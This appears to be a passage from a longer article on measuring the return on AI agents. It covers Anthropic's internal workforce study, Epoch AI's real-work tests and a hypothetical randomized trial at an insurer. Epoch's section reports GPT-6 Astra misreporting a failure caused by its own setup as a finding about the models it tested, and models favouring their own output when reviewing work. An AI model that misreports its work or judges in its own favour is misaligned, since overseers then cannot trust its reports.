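If most of the savings come from reduced hiring, they will be hard to find in a company's accounts. Suppose a company with 500 employees grows by 10% in a year without hiring anyone. Its payroll doesn't show whether it would otherwise have hired 50 people or ten, so AI may have saved it 50 salaries or only ten.

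Reorganization also makes the return on AI harder to calculate, because managers' time is part of the cost and a department that rearranged its work might have improved somewhat even without AI. Still, the finding supports what Vasquez at AWS and Henderson at Caylent said about the need to change whole workflows. If an embedded engineer only connects a model to a database, the customer may miss most of the benefit.

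Anthropic has an interest in these results, and it sampled only companies that were using Claude, which left out those that had tried it and given up. Such interviews can help show how companies gain from AI, but they cannot establish what share of companies do.

Price had become a larger part of the question by then. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, isn't worth its price for many tasks. Their benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, focuses on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. They intentionally left out government and real estate.

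The most capable model may therefore give a lower return than a cheaper one. If a model costs the insurer $2 a claim and saves $12, the insurer gains $10. If a stronger model costs $8 and saves $15, the insurer gains only $7. Engineers who can tell which claims need the stronger model could be worth a lot to the insurer, though AWS would earn less from usage if they sent most claims to the cheaper one.

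Spending on AI rose sharply in 2026, as the sevenfold increase in large companies' use of Bedrock suggests. Managers presumably expect to gain something from this spending, but it does not show that AI has been worth the cost, because a company that is afraid of falling behind may spend heavily before it has any results.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Much more detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026) describes how AI agents had changed the work of the company's staff. The study used employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, calendars, patterns of internal messages and interviews with 17 employees, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026).

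Output per person rose quickly. Engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025, sales staff closed more deals each, and the company processed more contracts. But Anthropic also tripled in size within a year while its revenue grew sharply, so these figures alone can't separate the effect of the agents from that of strong demand, which also helps salespeople close more deals.

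Wilmers and colleagues therefore also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They compared each engineer's output before and after that month, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone at the company in a given month. This method avoids attributing the effects of the engineers' talent to the agents, as a simple comparison of the two groups would if the best engineers adopted agents first.

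The adopters added a lot more code after they started using agents. The agents' code also seemed no worse than people's. When the researchers compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the system, they found no difference in how often someone later deleted or reversed it.

The method doesn't account for every other reason an engineer might write more code. She might start using agents in the same month she begins a large new project, and would then have written more code anyway. The researchers caution that "tool adoption is not random" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026). They also caution that more code does not necessarily mean better code or "business impact".

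Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output need not have grown as much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded from Anthropic's figure that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. He gives this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

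A company that counted code would report a gain of 700%, though its useful output may have risen by only a little over 100%, which would still be remarkable. Counting claims processed or messages answered could overstate the gain in the same way.

#### Six agent hours for every employee hour

By August, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. 박 reports that the ratio in the research organization was 19 to one.

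These hours are not equivalent to a person's. The researchers counted sessions that employees had started themselves and added the time of any subagents, which are extra agents that the first one assigns parts of a task. Ten subagents working for an hour would add about ten hours to the total. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones. For employees, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

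#### The limit of human attention

The agents' speed created a new problem because people could not keep up with them. In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, a model that worked twice as fast would shorten a 100-minute session by only ten minutes.

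The researchers calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Someone in marketing and communications would need 12 hours, and someone in finance and accounting would need 43, which is more than a normal working week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, which, as Hochstein points out, is more than the 168 hours in a week.

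Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents and by having some agents review other agents' work. The share of their sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, although some of the increase was due to the company's growth.

If adjusters at the insurer spent three minutes checking each of the 50,000 claims the agent handles a year, the checks would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one full-time job. At 15 minutes each, they would take 12,500 hours, or about six jobs. The adjusters' pay for this time is part of the system's cost, but it is easy to overlook because they are already on the payroll. A well-designed rule for which claims need human review could save more money than a better model, and writing such rules is a large part of what embedded engineers offer.

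#### Why other companies may gain less

Anthropic is an unusual company to learn from. Its employees know its models better than almost any customer could, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. It was founded about five years before the study and has rebuilt its work around AI, while an insurer may have to connect an agent to a decades-old claims system. Code also suits AI agents well because engineers can test it at once, whereas a wrongly refused insurance claim may not come to light for months.

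The study doesn't give a return on investment either. None of the main measures 박 lists is a cost, and Anthropic presumably doesn't pay the prices it charges its customers. An agent that runs for six hours to save an employee 20 minutes might make sense for Anthropic but waste money at a company that pays by the token.

Hiring fewer junior engineers may also create costs that appear after the study period. The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, as managers looked for people with judgment who could work independently. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as juniors. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money now, but it may later have to pay a great deal for experienced engineers or pay to use a supplier's.

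### Epoch AI's test on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested how much of its own staff's work six models could do. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer who looked only at the index might have chosen the weaker model for this work.

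In an earlier round in October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks such as designing a chart or planning a research project, using the same requirements a human employee would have to meet. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements. Epoch counts that score as a failure because the work on every task would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

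A busy manager could miss some of the failures. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models, though its own setup caused the problem. A company without an expert to check the work could have put that finding in a presentation.

Work that fails Epoch's standard can still save money. If a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking and correcting a model's attempt takes four, the company saves six hours of pay, less the cost of the model. If finding the errors takes eleven hours, the company would have done better to have the employee do the task from scratch. Both cases can have the same average score, because one serious error can take longer to find than ten obvious ones.

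In the November test, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a risk for companies that use agents to review other agents, as several of the engineers' methods do. The review will catch some errors, but a person still has to decide whether the result is good.

Epoch's results therefore support involving skilled people, though not necessarily people from a supplier. Epoch's own staff caught these errors, and they knew what good work looked like there. At the insurer, an adjuster is more likely than an AWS engineer to notice that a payment for a ruined ceiling is too low, even though the engineer would write better software.

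The models are also improving fast. The best score rose by 17 points between the October and November tests, if the two are comparable. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch has now partly automated that step. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. A company calculating the value of embedded engineers today should expect some of their work to become unnecessary within the life of the system they build.

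### Separating the engineers from the AI

A project can pay well even if the engineers add little, because the customer might have done as well with its own staff and the same model. BBVA's account comes closest of the customers' accounts to comparing results with and without an outside engineer, because the bank had built its own credit risk tool before OpenAI's engineer arrived. But better models may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

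A fair test would need three groups. Suppose the insurer has 12 regional claims offices that do similar work, and randomly assigns four to each group. One group carries on as before, one gets a claims agent built by the insurer's own staff, and one gets a claims agent built by a team of embedded engineers. Both teams use the same model, and if a better one comes out, both switch on the same day.

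After a year, the insurer compares the full cost of settling a claim, including adjusters' time, model usage and any wrong payments. These results are invented:

| Offices | Fall in cost per claim |
|---|---|
| No agent | $2 |
| Agent built by the insurer's staff | $10 |
| Agent built by embedded engineers | $16 |

Costs fell by $2 per claim even without an agent, perhaps because a mild winter made claims simpler. The agent built by the insurer's staff saved another $8, and the engineers saved $6 more. Over 50,000 claims a year, that $6 comes to $300,000. If the pod's fee is $120,000, as in the earlier example, the insurer earns a 150% return on it. A supplier that compared only the last four offices with the year before would take credit for the whole $16, or $800,000, and report a return of 567%.

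If the agent built by the insurer's own staff becomes just as good as the pod's after six months, the engineers have contributed only half a year of the extra saving, or $150,000, which barely covers the fee. The insurer should therefore keep measuring well after the pod has left. That would also show whether its staff can keep the pod's agent running.

The four offices that had no agent could start in the second year, two with each team. Every office would then eventually get an agent, and the insurer could check again whether the first result holds. Assigning the offices at random matters because managers tend to give a new tool to their most enthusiastic office, which would probably have improved faster than the others anyway.

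The two teams would have to work separately, which would be awkward. Once the pod has connected its agent to the payment system, the insurer's staff will want to use the same connection. If they did, the test would understate what the engineers contributed, but withholding the code for a year would cost the insurer money. With only twelve offices, one bad storm could also distort the results for a whole group, so the insurer would need several months of figures from before the start and should compare only similar claims.

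The insurer should choose its measures before anyone starts work. In TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, Mahesh Kumar, the marketing chief of the software company Acceldata, warns against judging success by the number of engineers hired or prototypes finished. He prefers measures such as the time to reach production, whether people keep using the system, its measurable value to the business and whether the customer can manage without help. The insurer should not rely on time to production alone, because it favors embedded engineers, who specialize in speed.

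A supplier could run a much larger test than any single customer. AWS's head of partnerships has said that demand for its engineers exceeds supply, so some customers have to wait anyway. AWS could choose at random which similar customers get a pod first and record the same measures at all of them. Those still waiting could build with their own staff or a partner, as they would if AWS had never offered them engineers.
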